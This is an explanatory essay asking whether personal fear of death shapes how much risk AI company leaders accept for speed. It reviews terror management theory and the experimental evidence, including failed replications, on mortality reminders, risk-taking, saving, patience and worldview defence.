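# Does personal fear of death shape how much risk AI leaders accept for speed?

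## What would it mean for fear of death to shape a decision about AI speed?

Psychologists have long suspected that fear of death motivates some ambition, political conviction and risk-taking, and they have tested the idea in experiments for about forty years. This matters for AI because a small number of company heads, directors, investors and officials decide how fast the most advanced systems arrive, and some of them have spoken publicly about their own mortality. AI might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them, but it might also kill everyone, including them.

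Fear of death shapes a decision about AI speed only if the same person, with the same information and commercial position but less fear, would have decided differently. This test is hard to meet, because a chief executive can dread dying, say so in interviews, and still pick the release date that anyone else in the job would have picked.

### Who decides, and what they decide

The speed of AI development depends on many people's choices. Company heads choose when to start training a model, when to release it, whether to halt a run that looks unsafe, and how much computing power to move from research to safeguards. Boards can review or resist those choices. Large investors determine how much money is available, and officials set the legal requirements for everyone.

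OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a good example of these company decisions. OpenAI published it in August after a security incident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also added monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a further decision to expand testing and security before releasing Astra.

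Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, made a comparable choice about when to begin. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation from November. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, even a slight shift in one leader's risk tolerance (how large a chance of a bad outcome a person accepts for a given gain) could matter at the margin.

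But few of these people decide alone. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Outside money and politics also affect these decisions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a day in September when six companies signed a one-page White House accord that left them largely to police themselves, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Spending, regulation and the date of a stock-market listing all affect how fast the work goes, and different people control each.

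### Terror management theory

Terror management theory is the best-known account of how fear of death might affect such decisions. It holds that people keep death anxiety down by defending their cultural beliefs and self-esteem. Death anxiety means a person's lasting level of fear about dying, as measured by questionnaire. As *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains, the theory draws on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker.

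Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021) set out the reasoning in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Three of the four had developed the theory since the 1980s. People want to stay alive, as other animals do, but they are also intelligent enough to know that they will die. Together, these two facts should create a constant potential for terror. Most people do not live in terror, so something must be holding it back.

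The first proposed defence is a cultural worldview, a shared set of beliefs about what the world is like and what counts as a good life. A worldview also offers people who live up to it a way to outlast death, either literally, as with heaven or reincarnation, or symbolically, as when they contribute to a family, a nation or a body of work that will outlive them. The second defence is self-esteem, the sense that one is meeting the worldview's standards and so has earned the permanence it promises. Pyszczynski and colleagues now add close relationships as a third. One could imagine an AI executive who sees technological progress as the great human project and whose self-esteem depends on leading it, though the theory doesn't imply that executives think this way.

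The theory predicts that reminders of death will make people cling harder to their worldview, and that boosting their self-esteem will make them less anxious when something threatens them. An attack on their worldview should raise death-thought accessibility, which is how readily death-related ideas come to mind, and defending the worldview should lower it again.

While people are consciously thinking about death, they respond to the threat itself by pushing the thought away, telling themselves they are not at risk, or resolving to live more healthily. Once the thought has slipped to the edge of awareness, other defences take over that have no logical connection with death. An AI leader could come back from a funeral and argue more fiercely for beating a rival company or country without noticing any link between the two.

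### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test the theory by reminding people of their own death, which creates a state called mortality salience. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual procedure. After some neutral questionnaires, participants write two short answers. One group describes the emotions they feel when they think about their own death and what they think will happen to them as they die. A control group answers the same questions about something else, often watching television or dental pain. Dental pain is the better choice because it is unpleasant but not fatal, which helps to separate a response to death from a response to anything unpleasant.

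Participants then spend a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as reading a dull story. Because of the two stages just described, researchers want conscious thoughts of death to fade before they measure anything. Participants then make a judgement. In the classic version, they read an essay critical of the United States, supposedly by an immigrant, and rate its author on seven-point scales. If American participants who wrote about death rate the author lower than the control group does, the researchers count this as worldview defence, which means judging people who support one's beliefs more warmly and people who threaten those beliefs more harshly.

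Participants in this procedure give their opinion of a stranger's essay minutes after a writing exercise, and nothing of consequence depends on their answer. Applying the result to a decision about a training run would require assuming that the effect extends to risk and money, lasts for the weeks over which companies deliberate, and persists when colleagues and lawyers are involved.

It also matters how large the effect is. Psychologists report this as an effect size, a standardised measure of how much a treatment changes an outcome. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, provide a convenient example in the 2012 experiment by Trafimow and Hughes that they set out to repeat. Participants had to make words out of a jumble of letters. Those who had just written about their own death produced 0.94 death-related words on average, and everyone else produced 0.58,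 a difference of 0.36 words. Individual scores in the experiment varied with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about one word, so dividing the difference by the spread gives

d = (0.94 − 0.58) / 0.98 ≈ 0.37.

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen person from the death group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This is equivalent to a correlation of r = .18. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, recommends that future replications assume the same figure for reminders of death. An earlier average was about twice as high, while several recent replications found no worldview defence at all.

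Even taken at face value, an effect of this size is a shift in a group average. Many people in the death group behave as they would have anyway, and no one can tell from the statistics which ones.

### Four routes from death to a decision

People who suspect that mortality drives the AI race often treat several different ideas as one. The ideas involve different mental processes, and not all of them imply that AI leaders would move faster.

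A momentary reminder is the one that the standard experiment imitates. A diagnosis, a bereavement or a near miss on the road brings death to mind, and for some time afterwards the leader defends their worldview harder. Which way this pushes depends on the worldview. Someone who already believes in winning the race should want to go faster, while someone whose self-respect rests on being the careful one should become more careful. The prediction is amplification, and anyone who claims that reminders of death simply make leaders reckless has added something that the theory does not contain. (The conscious stage is no more decisive, since denying a danger and taking precautions against it are both listed among its defences.)

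Lasting death anxiety is a trait, so it should show up as a steady pattern over years of decisions rather than a sudden change after bad news. A person who is very afraid of dying should give extra weight to whichever death seems closest. If that is cancer or old age, and the person believes AI will bring the remedy, the fear should favour speed; if it is an AI catastrophe, the fear should favour delay. Some evidence from politics suggests that the trait and a reminder of death can have different effects. *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) pooled 134 samples and found no reliable association between fear of death and conservatism, but a small effect of mortality salience, with r between .08 and .13. So we could not predict how an executive would react to a reminder of death from a questionnaire score showing unusual fear of it, or infer the score from the reaction.

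The wish to leave a legacy is an everyday form of symbolic immortality. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* gives job promotions and a building named after one's family as examples. Having built the first superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, would presumably be a greater legacy than either. This motive should mostly push leaders towards speed, because credit goes to whoever is first and a founder has only one lifetime in which to be first. But a legacy needs somebody left to remember it, so a leader who wants one should accept the risk of an embarrassing product failure far more readily than a risk of human extinction. Some may also prefer to be remembered as the person who slowed AI down in time. Basu writes that President Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy,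 but this need not reflect fear, since many politicians care about their legacies without any special dread of dying.

The last route is a calculation. A leader may expect AI to cure a disease they have, or to slow ageing, and think that a delay of some years would mean dying before the treatment arrives. Wanting to go faster is then a reasoned preference, whatever one thinks of its ethics, and doesn't require anxiety. The leader has a reason to favour speed as long as the added chance that AI kills them first does not outweigh the gain, and that reason is stronger if they are old or ill. It should disappear if they expect to be alive for the treatment on either timetable, or to miss it on both.

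A person can hope that AI will speed up medical research and still favor slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because it looked like the most effective way to speed up that work. In the same essay, he argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

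Fear of death can also be a much more direct reason to go slower, if the fear is that AI itself will kill people. Explaining why he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he sees a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). His argument concerns everyone and does not depend on personal fear of death, but a reader who accepted it and wanted very much to stay alive would have a selfish reason to slow down too.

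Fear of death could push an AI leader towards either speed or caution. Pyszczynski and colleagues point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic some people insisted the virus was no worse than flu, while surveys suggested that 92% followed the guidelines for avoiding infection at least to some extent. They interpret both responses as defences against the same fear of death. On this account, an AI executive who dismisses talk of catastrophe and one who halts a training run could be responding to the same fear. Because the theory fits both decisions, it is rather too flexible to explain either one after the fact.

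### What evidence would show it in a particular leader?

The remedy is to state the prediction before looking at what a leader did. An investigator would have to specify the route by which fear of death is supposed to affect the decision, which way it should push the leader given what they already believed, and when it should do so.

To test whether a momentary reminder of death affected a leader, an investigator would need a dated event followed soon afterwards by a decision that departed from the leader's earlier pattern. Rivals facing the same market and safety findings would have to show no similar departure. Illness is a poor test on its own because it brings pain, uncertainty and time away from work along with thoughts of death. Laboratory studies address this problem with the dental-pain condition, but there is no such control group outside the laboratory. To test the effect of lasting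 death anxiety, the investigator would need questionnaire scores taken before the decisions in question, from enough leaders to see whether the more fearful ones chose differently.

A legacy motive should show in what a leader gives up. Accepting less money or a worse product to be first, or to keep one's name on the result, is better evidence than a speech about history. The calculated wish to live long enough to benefit from a cure leads to the most specific predictions. Someone who acts on it should favour medical uses of AI over, say, advertising, and should lose interest in speed if convinced that the cure is fifty years away. Good medical news should also make them less interested in speed.

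None of this would be enough without evidence that the leader's preference decided the outcome. At OpenAI, that would mean showing that the leadership had rejected the advisory group's recommendation, or that the board's committee had deferred to the leadership. Internal minutes and messages could show this, but public statements mostly cannot, since an executive may talk about curing ageing because they often think about it or because it helps to raise money.

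The four routes also differ in how useful the leader's own account is as evidence. A person who has worked out that they want AI before they die knows it, and could write it down or admit it under oath. If the theory is right, a person influenced by worldview defence would sincerely deny that death had anything to do with their decision, but so would a person who wasn't influenced by it, so a denial can't distinguish between them.

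## Do reminders of death make people take more risks?

Experimenters have reported that reminders of death make some people drive faster and gamble badly, and make others save more money and wait longer for a reward. Terror management researchers explain the difference by self-esteem. They argue that after a reminder, people take the risks that make them feel valuable and avoid others. If they are right, someone who knew what an AI leader was proud of could predict whether a reminder would make that leader take more risks or fewer. Experiments on driving give this explanation some support. Experiments on money give it much less, and two of their best-known findings shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

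### Driving, drugs and card games

The classic evidence that reminders of death can increase risk-taking comes from *The impact of mortality salience on reckless driving* (Taubman-Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer, 1999), which reports four studies in Israel with 603 participants. They were all male soldiers aged 18 to 21, according to the team's Hebrew-language article on the same studies. Each soldier first reported how much driving mattered to his self-esteem, and half then received a reminder of death. The researchers measured either how recklessly the soldiers said they would drive or how fast they drove in a simulator.

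The reminder led to riskier driving only among soldiers who considered driving relevant to their self-esteem. In the fourth study, half of each group also received praise for their driving, and the praise eliminated the effect.

Driving recklessly is a strange response to the thought of dying, since it makes death more likely. Terror management theory explains it as a way for young men to gain self-esteem, which reduces their fear of death. On this account, someone who has just been praised doesn't need to gain more self-esteem by driving boldly. But nobody can die in a simulator, so while the soldiers' speeds suggest that they wanted to drive impressively, it is less clear that they would have accepted a larger chance of a fatal crash.

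The effect may also be limited to men. Taubman-Ben-Ari and Findler, in *Reckless driving and gender*, asked 206 young men and women how willing they were to drive recklessly in various situations. A reminder of death raised that willingness among men who valued driving, but not among other men or among women. In *Gender Differences in the Willingness to Engage in Risky Behavior*, Hirschberger, Florian and colleagues (2002) asked 101 American college students to rate their willingness to do various risky things, and asked 106 Israeli high-school students whether they would take drugs offered to them in three imaginary scenes. In both groups, a reminder of death made men more willing but had no such effect on women. Among the Israeli students, self-esteem altered the effect only when the person offering the drugs was a friend, perhaps because students will take a risk for a friend's good opinion.

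These are mostly measures of what people say they would do, which can be a poor guide to what they do. Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer, in *Does a threat appeal moderate reckless driving?*, showed 109 people across two studies either a film about road trauma or a neutral one. In one study, the trauma film lowered participants' stated intentions to drive recklessly, but in the other it raised their speed in a driving simulator. We therefore don't know whether the same drivers would have said they would be careful and then driven faster. *Mortality Salience Enhances Safety Attitudes Without Reducing Risk-Taking in Junior Firefighters* reports a similar result from an experiment with 300 firefighters. An executive who talks more carefully about safety after a health scare may still be taking as much risk as before.

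Two further experiments are closer to business decisions. Landau and Greenberg (2006) found that a reminder of death could lead people with high self-esteem to make risky decisions. Hart, Schwabach and Solomon (2010), in *Going for broke*, used the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay out large sums but lose players even more overall, which players have to discover as they go. As predicted, participants who had thought about their own death made riskier choices and did worse.

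But the players may have done worse on this task either because they wanted bigger gambles or because they were slower to notice which decks were losing them money. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because people in an earlier experiment who had contemplated their own death also did worse on word puzzles and other mental tests that involved no gambling. An AI leader who wanted bigger gambles would knowingly accept a worse bet, while one who was slower to notice losses would misjudge the odds, and colleagues who were thinking clearly could point out that mistake.

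### Saving money and waiting for it

Other experimenters have found that reminders of death make people thriftier. In one of the four experiments in *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety* (Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and Kesebir, 2013), 92 employed Polish adults filled in a questionnaire about either fear of death or fear of dental pain. They then did a crossword and imagined wanting a television they couldn't yet afford. In the death group, 49% chose to save up for five months before buying it, compared with 24% of the dental-pain group. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052). The percentages imply that there were 47 people in the death group and 45 in the dental-pain group, but the paper's description of its method reverses these numbers, presumably by mistake.

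The team then asked people to divide an imaginary windfall between saving and spending. Among 88 Polish adults given 10,000 złoty (about $3,330) to allocate, those who had answered questions about death saved 6,386 złoty on average, compared with 4,818 for those who had answered questions about dental pain. Among 81 Americans given $10,000, the figures were $7,622 and $6,635. Both differences are around half a standard deviation, which is larger than usual for this kind of experiment. But because the money was imaginary, participants gave up nothing by saving it.

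Zaleskiewicz and colleagues think that saving money calms people because it gives them a sense of control over the future, and because most people consider it wise and so feel good about doing it. They also tested whether thinking about saving reduces fear of death. They asked 120 Polish adults to imagine the benefits of saving a large sum, of spending it on luxuries, or of good weather the next day, and then to answer twelve yes-or-no questions about fear of death. People who had imagined saving gave an average of 4.6 fearful answers, compared with 5.8 for those who had imagined spending and 7.1 for those who had imagined good weather.

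Saving requires patience, and psychologists measure patience through delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, had 118 American students write about either their own death or a painful dental procedure. The students then chose between $50 now and a larger sum in three months, with the larger sum rising in $5 steps until they agreed to wait. Those who had written about death agreed at $66.67 on average, and the others at $72.84. Dividing the immediate sum by the delayed one gives the value today of a dollar that arrives in three months:

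50 / 66.67 ≈ 0.75 for the death group, and 50 / 72.84 ≈ 0.69 for the dental-pain group.

A thought of death was thus worth about six cents on the dollar in extra patience. The choices were again hypothetical.

The result has not held up well. In *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, Tunney and Raybould (2022) first found an error in the original calculations. The formula converts each answer to a yearly rate, where 1 means perfect patience. A student who refused to wait even for $100 should have scored 0.05, but Kelley and Schmeichel gave such students 1.1, which is above the score for perfect patience. This probably explains why their published average rates make the death group look less patient, contrary to their dollar figures. With the error corrected, the original data show more patience in the death group (d = 0.58).

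But when Tunney and Raybould repeated the experiment online with 189 people, in a preregistered study, the effect disappeared. If anything, the death group was slightly less patient, though the difference could easily be chance (p = .088). A standard 27-question test of delay discounting showed no difference either. The online setting is unlikely to explain this, because the same researchers also used it to repeat a third experiment, in which people imagined specific future events before each choice, and got almost exactly the same result as the first time.

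Kelley and Schmeichel suggested that the timing of the choice matters. Their students chose immediately after writing, and the researchers expected self-control to get worse once the thought of death had faded. This would reconcile their finding with the reckless driving, but it conflicts with the Polish experiments, where participants did a crossword first and still chose to save.

Patience is also different from caution. Someone who spends ten years on a start-up that will probably fail is patient but takes a large risk. Selling early at a poor price would be cautious but impatient. A more patient AI leader should be more willing to wait for better safety work if waiting improves the eventual result, but might also be more willing to put years of investment into a dangerous project.

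### Rich and poor childhoods

Reminders of death may lead some people to take more risks and others to take fewer. Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Mortality and Socioeconomic Status on Risk and Delayed Rewards*, derived this prediction from life history theory, a framework in evolutionary biology. The theory holds that an animal does better to take what it can get now and reproduce early if life is short and unpredictable, but to grow and invest if life is safe. The researchers proposed that childhood disposes people to one strategy or the other, and that the difference emerges when they see signs of danger as adults.

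In three experiments, students read a fake *New York Times* article about rising violence and death in America. The control group in the first experiment read about a man looking for his lost keys. In the other two the control group read nothing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of death from that of any alarming article. Participants then made choices about money, such as between $400 for certain and a 50% chance of $800. After the article about violence, students who had felt relatively poor as children gambled more. Those who had felt relatively wealthy gambled less, but this decrease was statistically reliable only in the second experiment. Students from poorer backgrounds also leaned towards smaller, earlier payments, and those from richer backgrounds towards larger, later ones.

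The evidence on patience was already fragile in the second experiment. The researchers reported p = .048 for the difference between people with rich and poor childhoods, using a one-sided test, which favours the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about .08, which is above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

Pepper et al. (2017), in *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, repeated the second experiment three times in Britain, registering their plans in advance and using an article about stabbings instead of shootings. Childhood wealth made no reliable difference to the effect in any of the three experiments or in their combined data. The British article left readers less uncertain about the future than the American one had, so it may have been a weaker treatment. But the British readers who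 felt most unsafe afterwards took fewer risks, whatever their childhood had been like. The article tended to make men more patient and women less patient, which was the only pattern that recurred and one that nobody had predicted. It fits poorly with the driving studies, in which it was men who became reckless.

A larger test followed in 2025. Joe Gladstone, Mallory Decker and Meredith Lehman wanted a more representative sample than the original students (University of Colorado Boulder, *How does growing up poor influence financial decision-making?*, 2025). They recruited more than 1,000 American adults, with an average age of about 40, and registered their plan in advance (Dolan, *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*, 2025). They found the predicted difference in risk-taking, but it came to less than one extra gamble in seven choices,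 and they found no effect on patience.

| Experiment | Participants | Did childhood wealth change the effect on risk? | Did it change the effect on patience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griskevicius and colleagues, experiment 1 | 97 US students | Yes | Not measured |
| Experiment 2 | 71 US students | Yes | Yes, weakly |
| Experiment 3 | 44 US students | Not measured | Yes |
| Pepper et al., replication 1 | 72 UK students | No | No |
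| Replication 2 | 159 UK adults | No | No |
| Replication 3 | 162 UK adults | No | No |
| Gladstone's team, as told by Dolan | Over 1,000 US adults | Yes, by less than one choice in seven | No |

An effect this small can't tell us how any individual would respond to a reminder of death. If the original result were solid, we could guess that a founder from a wealthy family would become more careful.

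### Does lasting fear of death have the same effect?

All of this evidence concerns momentary reminders of death. There is much less evidence on people with a lasting fear of death, such as an AI leader who has dreaded it since childhood. In two of their experiments, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues used a questionnaire about fear of death as the reminder. They could have checked whether the more fearful participants saved more, but they used the questionnaire only to bring death to mind and did not score the answers.

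*People who are more likely to die seem to care less about the future* (Hedrih, 2025) describes two correlational studies of people who had bought life insurance. Those whom insurers rated as having a higher risk of death were more impulsive, less conscientious and more focused on the present. This isn't evidence about fear, since how much a person fears death can differ from how likely they are to die. Impulsiveness could also cause the worse rating rather than result from a higher risk of death, because impulsive people may smoke more or drive worse.

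The experiments on reminders can't fill this gap, because reminders of death and a lasting fear of it were related differently to political conservatism. We don't know whether an unusually death-anxious executive will take more risks or fewer.

### Can self-esteem predict which way people will go?

The self-esteem account is the most promising explanation of these conflicting results. On this account, whether people take more risk after a reminder of death depends on what they base their self-esteem on. For example, a young man who admires fast drivers would drive faster, while someone who admires thrift would save more money.

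This rule predicts behavior only if researchers find out what participants value before reminding them of death. Taubman-Ben-Ari and colleagues did that with the soldiers, and an experiment on snacks used a similar method. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that the researchers first asked participants how much their bodies contributed to their sense of self. They then had them think about either the September 11 attacks or a local fire in which no one was hurt, and offered them chocolate cake or fruit salad. Among women whose self-esteem depended heavily on their bodies, 23% chose cake after thinking about the attacks, compared with 38% after thinking about the fire. The best argument for the rule is that, applied in advance, it correctly predicted recklessness in one setting and self-control in another.

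The rule fits women drivers less well. Some women in Taubman-Ben-Ari and Findler's experiment presumably cared about driving, yet the reminder of death did not make them more reckless. This may be because women earn admiration for driving safely. But asking people whether driving matters to them doesn't establish whether they are proud of being fast or of never having had an accident, and the rule predicts opposite behaviour in the two cases. The researchers' prediction about the soldiers therefore depended on an assumption about what young soldiers admire.

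It is also unclear which kind of self-esteem matters. Praise made the soldiers drive more safely after a reminder of death, as one would expect if self-esteem protects people from fear. But Landau and Greenberg found risky decisions among people with high self-esteem, who should have needed protection least. Perhaps confident people pursue esteem through success because they expect to succeed. *The terror management underpinnings of risky behavior*, a review chapter, emphasises that self-esteem in specific areas of life matters as well as overall self-esteem. However, a researcher who can choose between the two after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that fits them.

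The account can explain almost any finding about money. Terror management researchers found that reminders of death made people want Lexus cars and Rolex watches, and explained this by the self-esteem that comes from status. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues later found that reminders made people save, and explained this by the self-esteem that comes from prudence. They cited national surveys showing that most people approve of saving, but didn't measure whether their own participants took pride in it. Tunney and Raybould make a similar complaint about patience. Researchers can explain impatience after a reminder of death by saying that people doubt they will live to collect the reward, or explain patience by saying that people have learned to value the future.

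The wider literature on consumers has the same weakness. *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain* (Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 112 experiments and found that outcomes were inconsistent and that researchers had chosen which personal differences to test more or less at random. It combined 70 of the studies and estimated an average effect of g = 0.21, with similar results for wanting more possessions, preferring domestic products, and giving or sharing money. At that size, someone reminded of death would outscore someone who wasn't about 56 times in 100. Because wanting more and giving more both count as predicted responses, the average is little help in predicting which one to expect.

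Researchers can therefore use the self-esteem rule to predict whether a reminder of death will make someone take more or fewer risks, but only if they already know what that person is proud of and which behaviour would earn that pride. Without knowing both, they can only use the rule to describe the result afterwards.

### Two AI leaders

Suppose the heads of two AI companies have the same health scare, and an investigator knows from years of their decisions what each is proud of. Anna's self-esteem rests on building the most capable AI first, and Ben's on building AI safely. The rule predicts that once the scare is no longer on their minds, Anna will be readier to start a large training run before new monitoring is in place, or to cut a month of testing to release before a rival. It predicts that Ben will want longer tests and more outside review, even if this loses him customers and investors.

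So Ben also takes more risk, but with his company's money and position. Anna would accept a greater chance of an accident and Ben a greater chance of commercial failure, so it is too vague to ask whether a reminder of death raises either one's risk tolerance. The laboratory evidence is much closer to Ben's kind of risk than to Anna's. Except in the driving experiments, participants took chances with their own health or with small or imaginary sums, and researchers did not measure whether a reminder of death made them more willing to endanger other people.

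A third leader, Clara, is harder to predict. She believes the most careful company has to be ahead, or a careless one will set the pace, and she is proud of being both careful and ahead. If she speeds up after a health scare, one can say she was defending her lead, and if she slows down, her reputation for care. An investigator would need to have seen, before the scare, which one she gave up when she couldn't have both.

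Praising the soldiers' driving removed the effect of the death reminder, which suggests a better test than watching for haste alone. If Anna's haste comes from a need for self-esteem, a health scare should hurry her more when her latest model has just lost to a rival's than when it has just won and people are praising her. Losing to a rival gives any company head a commercial reason to hurry, with or without a health scare, so the sign of fear of death would be extra haste that appears only when the scare and the defeat come together.

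## Do reminders of death strengthen ideology and loyalty to one's own group?

Early experiments on terror management found that people who had just thought about their own death became much harsher towards those who violated their beliefs, and much warmer towards those who upheld them. Several of these effects look too large to be true, and some later studies failed to find this pattern, which is called worldview defence. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the effect. Reminders of death have apparently pushed people towards their own convictions, towards conservative leaders, and towards whatever value an experimenter had just mentioned. For an AI leader, these could mean quite different things, such as more devotion to the company's mission or more enthusiasm for beating China.

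### Bail for a prostitute

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) sent questionnaires to municipal court judges in a large American city, and 22 judges returned them. Half the questionnaires included the two questions about one's own death. Every judge then read a case file on a woman accused of prostitution, in nearly the same format that the court used, and set her bail. The judges who had written about death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others.

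Judges are trained to decide on facts and law, and they rule on bail regularly, so this study is closer to an executive's situation than most laboratory work. But the defendant was imaginary, each group had only about eleven judges, and the result only narrowly reached statistical significance. The comparison group also had no writing task.

Rosenblatt and colleagues then ran similar experiments with students.

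| Experiment | Participants | Average bail after writing about death | Average bail in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 judges | $455 | $50 |
| 2 | 51 students with strong views on prostitution | $283 | $132 |
| 3 | 32 students | $438 | $134 |
| 4 | 83 students | $538 | $102 |
| 5 | 36 students | $474 | $220 after writing about food, $290 after no writing |

The second experiment is the most informative, because the researchers had measured beforehand what the students thought of prostitution. Among those who disapproved, the reminder of death raised bail from $78 to $414. Among those who were relatively tolerant, bail rose from $118 to $146, which could easily be chance. If thinking about death simply put people in a bad mood, the tolerant students should have become harsher too, and both groups might have given worse ratings to the experimenter who had handed them the questions,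 but they didn't.

In the third experiment, students also recommended a reward for a woman who had risked her safety to report a violent mugger. Those who had written about death recommended $3,476, compared with $1,112 from the others. Bad temper would not easily explain the larger reward. In the fifth experiment, researchers measured pulse and sweating and found no sign that physical agitation explained the higher bail.

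The fourth experiment fits less well, because even the relatively tolerant students raised bail, from $98 to $454. Rosenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this group of students disapproved of prostitution somewhat more overall, which may be the reason. Still, the tolerant students may have been enforcing what they took to be society's rule instead of defending their own conviction.

### Fellow Christians and hostile critics

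In *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990) tested whether reminders of death increase in-group favouritism (preferring members of one's own group over outsiders). They asked 46 Christian students to rate two other students, one apparently Christian and one apparently Jewish, on a scale from 6 to 42. Without a reminder of death, the ratings were about equal, at 27.7 for the Christian student and 28.9 for the Jewish student. With a reminder, the Christian student was rated higher, at 30.3, and the Jewish student lower, at 26.5.

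These shifts were two or three points, but they created a new preference. The evidence that students also applied anti-Semitic stereotypes was weaker. After thinking about death, they gave the Jewish student more traits such as "stingy" and "manipulative", but only if they had rated the Christian first.

A second study left out religion and varied only how much a future partner seemed to agree with the participant on 12 issues, from disciplining children to university grading. A reminder of death made students like a disagreeing partner less, but only if they scored high on authoritarianism, meaning respect for authority, conventional views and contempt for the weak. Greenberg and colleagues suggested that less authoritarian people may value open-mindedness, so defending their worldview would mean being tolerant. They had not measured whether these students valued open-mindedness.

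The third study is the most relevant to how a leader might treat critics. In it, 151 American students read one of three interviews about the United States and rated how much they liked the speaker on a scale from 3 to 27. Students who had first written about death rated a speaker who praised the country higher than students who had written about food did (17.8 compared with 14.4), and they rated a hostile speaker lower (9.4 compared with 13.6). The ratings depended on what the speaker said about the country, not on whether the researchers presented him as a Nobel Prize-winning Harvard professor or as the president of the American Communist Party.

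The remaining interview was nearly the same as the hostile one, and dismissed American promotion of democracy as "a total sham", but it left out the ending, in which the speaker called for violent overthrow of the government with help from foreign powers. The reminder of death had no effect on how much students liked the speaker in this milder version (13.8 in both groups). It turned them against the speaker who called for overthrow, but the study does not show that thinking about death makes people intolerant of criticism in general.

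Food was also a weaker comparison topic than dental pain, although *Deliver Us From Evil* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2004) later described the comparison group in this research as having thought about something unpleasant.

### Hot sauce and military force

In *Terror Management and Aggression*, McGregor, Greenberg and colleagues (1998) tested whether reminders of death make people harm a critic as well as dislike one. Participants chose how much hot sauce another person would have to eat. Those who had written about death chose an especially large amount for someone who had insulted their political views.

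Two of the other studies let participants both criticise the offender and administer the sauce. The death reminder had no effect on whichever came second, which suggests that harsh words and physical aggression serve the same purpose and that people need only one of them. In the last study, the other person had given the participant an unpleasant juice to drink instead of insulting anyone's politics. A reminder of death did not increase retaliation for the juice, so it apparently does not make people more vengeful about every grievance.

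Researchers later studied attitudes toward real violence. *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions* (University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, 2006) describes an experiment in which 40 Iranian undergraduates judged statements, supposedly written by fellow students, for and against martyrdom attacks on American targets. They normally preferred the opponent of such attacks, but after thinking about death they preferred the supporter and were more willing to consider joining the cause. In a companion experiment, 127 students at Rutgers University in New Jersey became more supportive of extreme military measures, including nuclear and chemical weapons, after thinking about death or the September 11 attacks rather than dental pain. The increase was greatest among conservatives.

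Terror management theory predicts this symmetry between the two countries, since each group was defending its own side. But *Does the Awareness of Mortality Shape People's Openness to Violence and Conflict?* reports three experiments in which Australian researchers found much less. A reminder of death did not significantly increase university students' support for extremist violence, or young Jewish Australians' support for violence against migrants. It did increase the Jewish participants' support for policies to fight extremism in Iraq and Syria. Perhaps reminders of death strengthen support for force that people already regard as legitimate, but do little to increase support for violence that their society condemns. That explanation came after the results, though, and it may not fit the Iranian students, who had initially preferred the pacifist.

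### The president and his challenger

The most famous political experiments concern George W. Bush. In October 2003, Landau and colleagues asked 97 Rutgers students to write about either death or watching television, and then to read a paragraph praising Bush and his war in Iraq. Agreement with the paragraph averaged 2.09 on a five-point scale in the television group and 4.16 in the death group, so a few minutes of writing about death had apparently shifted students from disagreement to agreement.

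The researchers reported that the reminder accounted for 55% of the variation in the students' answers. The equivalent d, assuming groups of equal size, is

d = 2 × √(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 2.2.

With an effect that large, a randomly chosen student from the death group would support Bush more than a randomly chosen student from the television group about 94 times in 100. The effect is around ten times the average in the consumer studies. Political attitudes are normally fairly stable, so it is hard to believe that two questions could change them that much.

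Landau and colleagues got similar results when the comparison group thought about an upcoming exam, and when students thought about September 11 instead of their own death. In May 2004, they approached 157 students in the Brooklyn College cafeteria and asked each about either Bush or John Kerry, his Democratic challenger. Students who had written about intense pain preferred Kerry, while those who had written about death preferred Bush and said they were more likely to vote for him.

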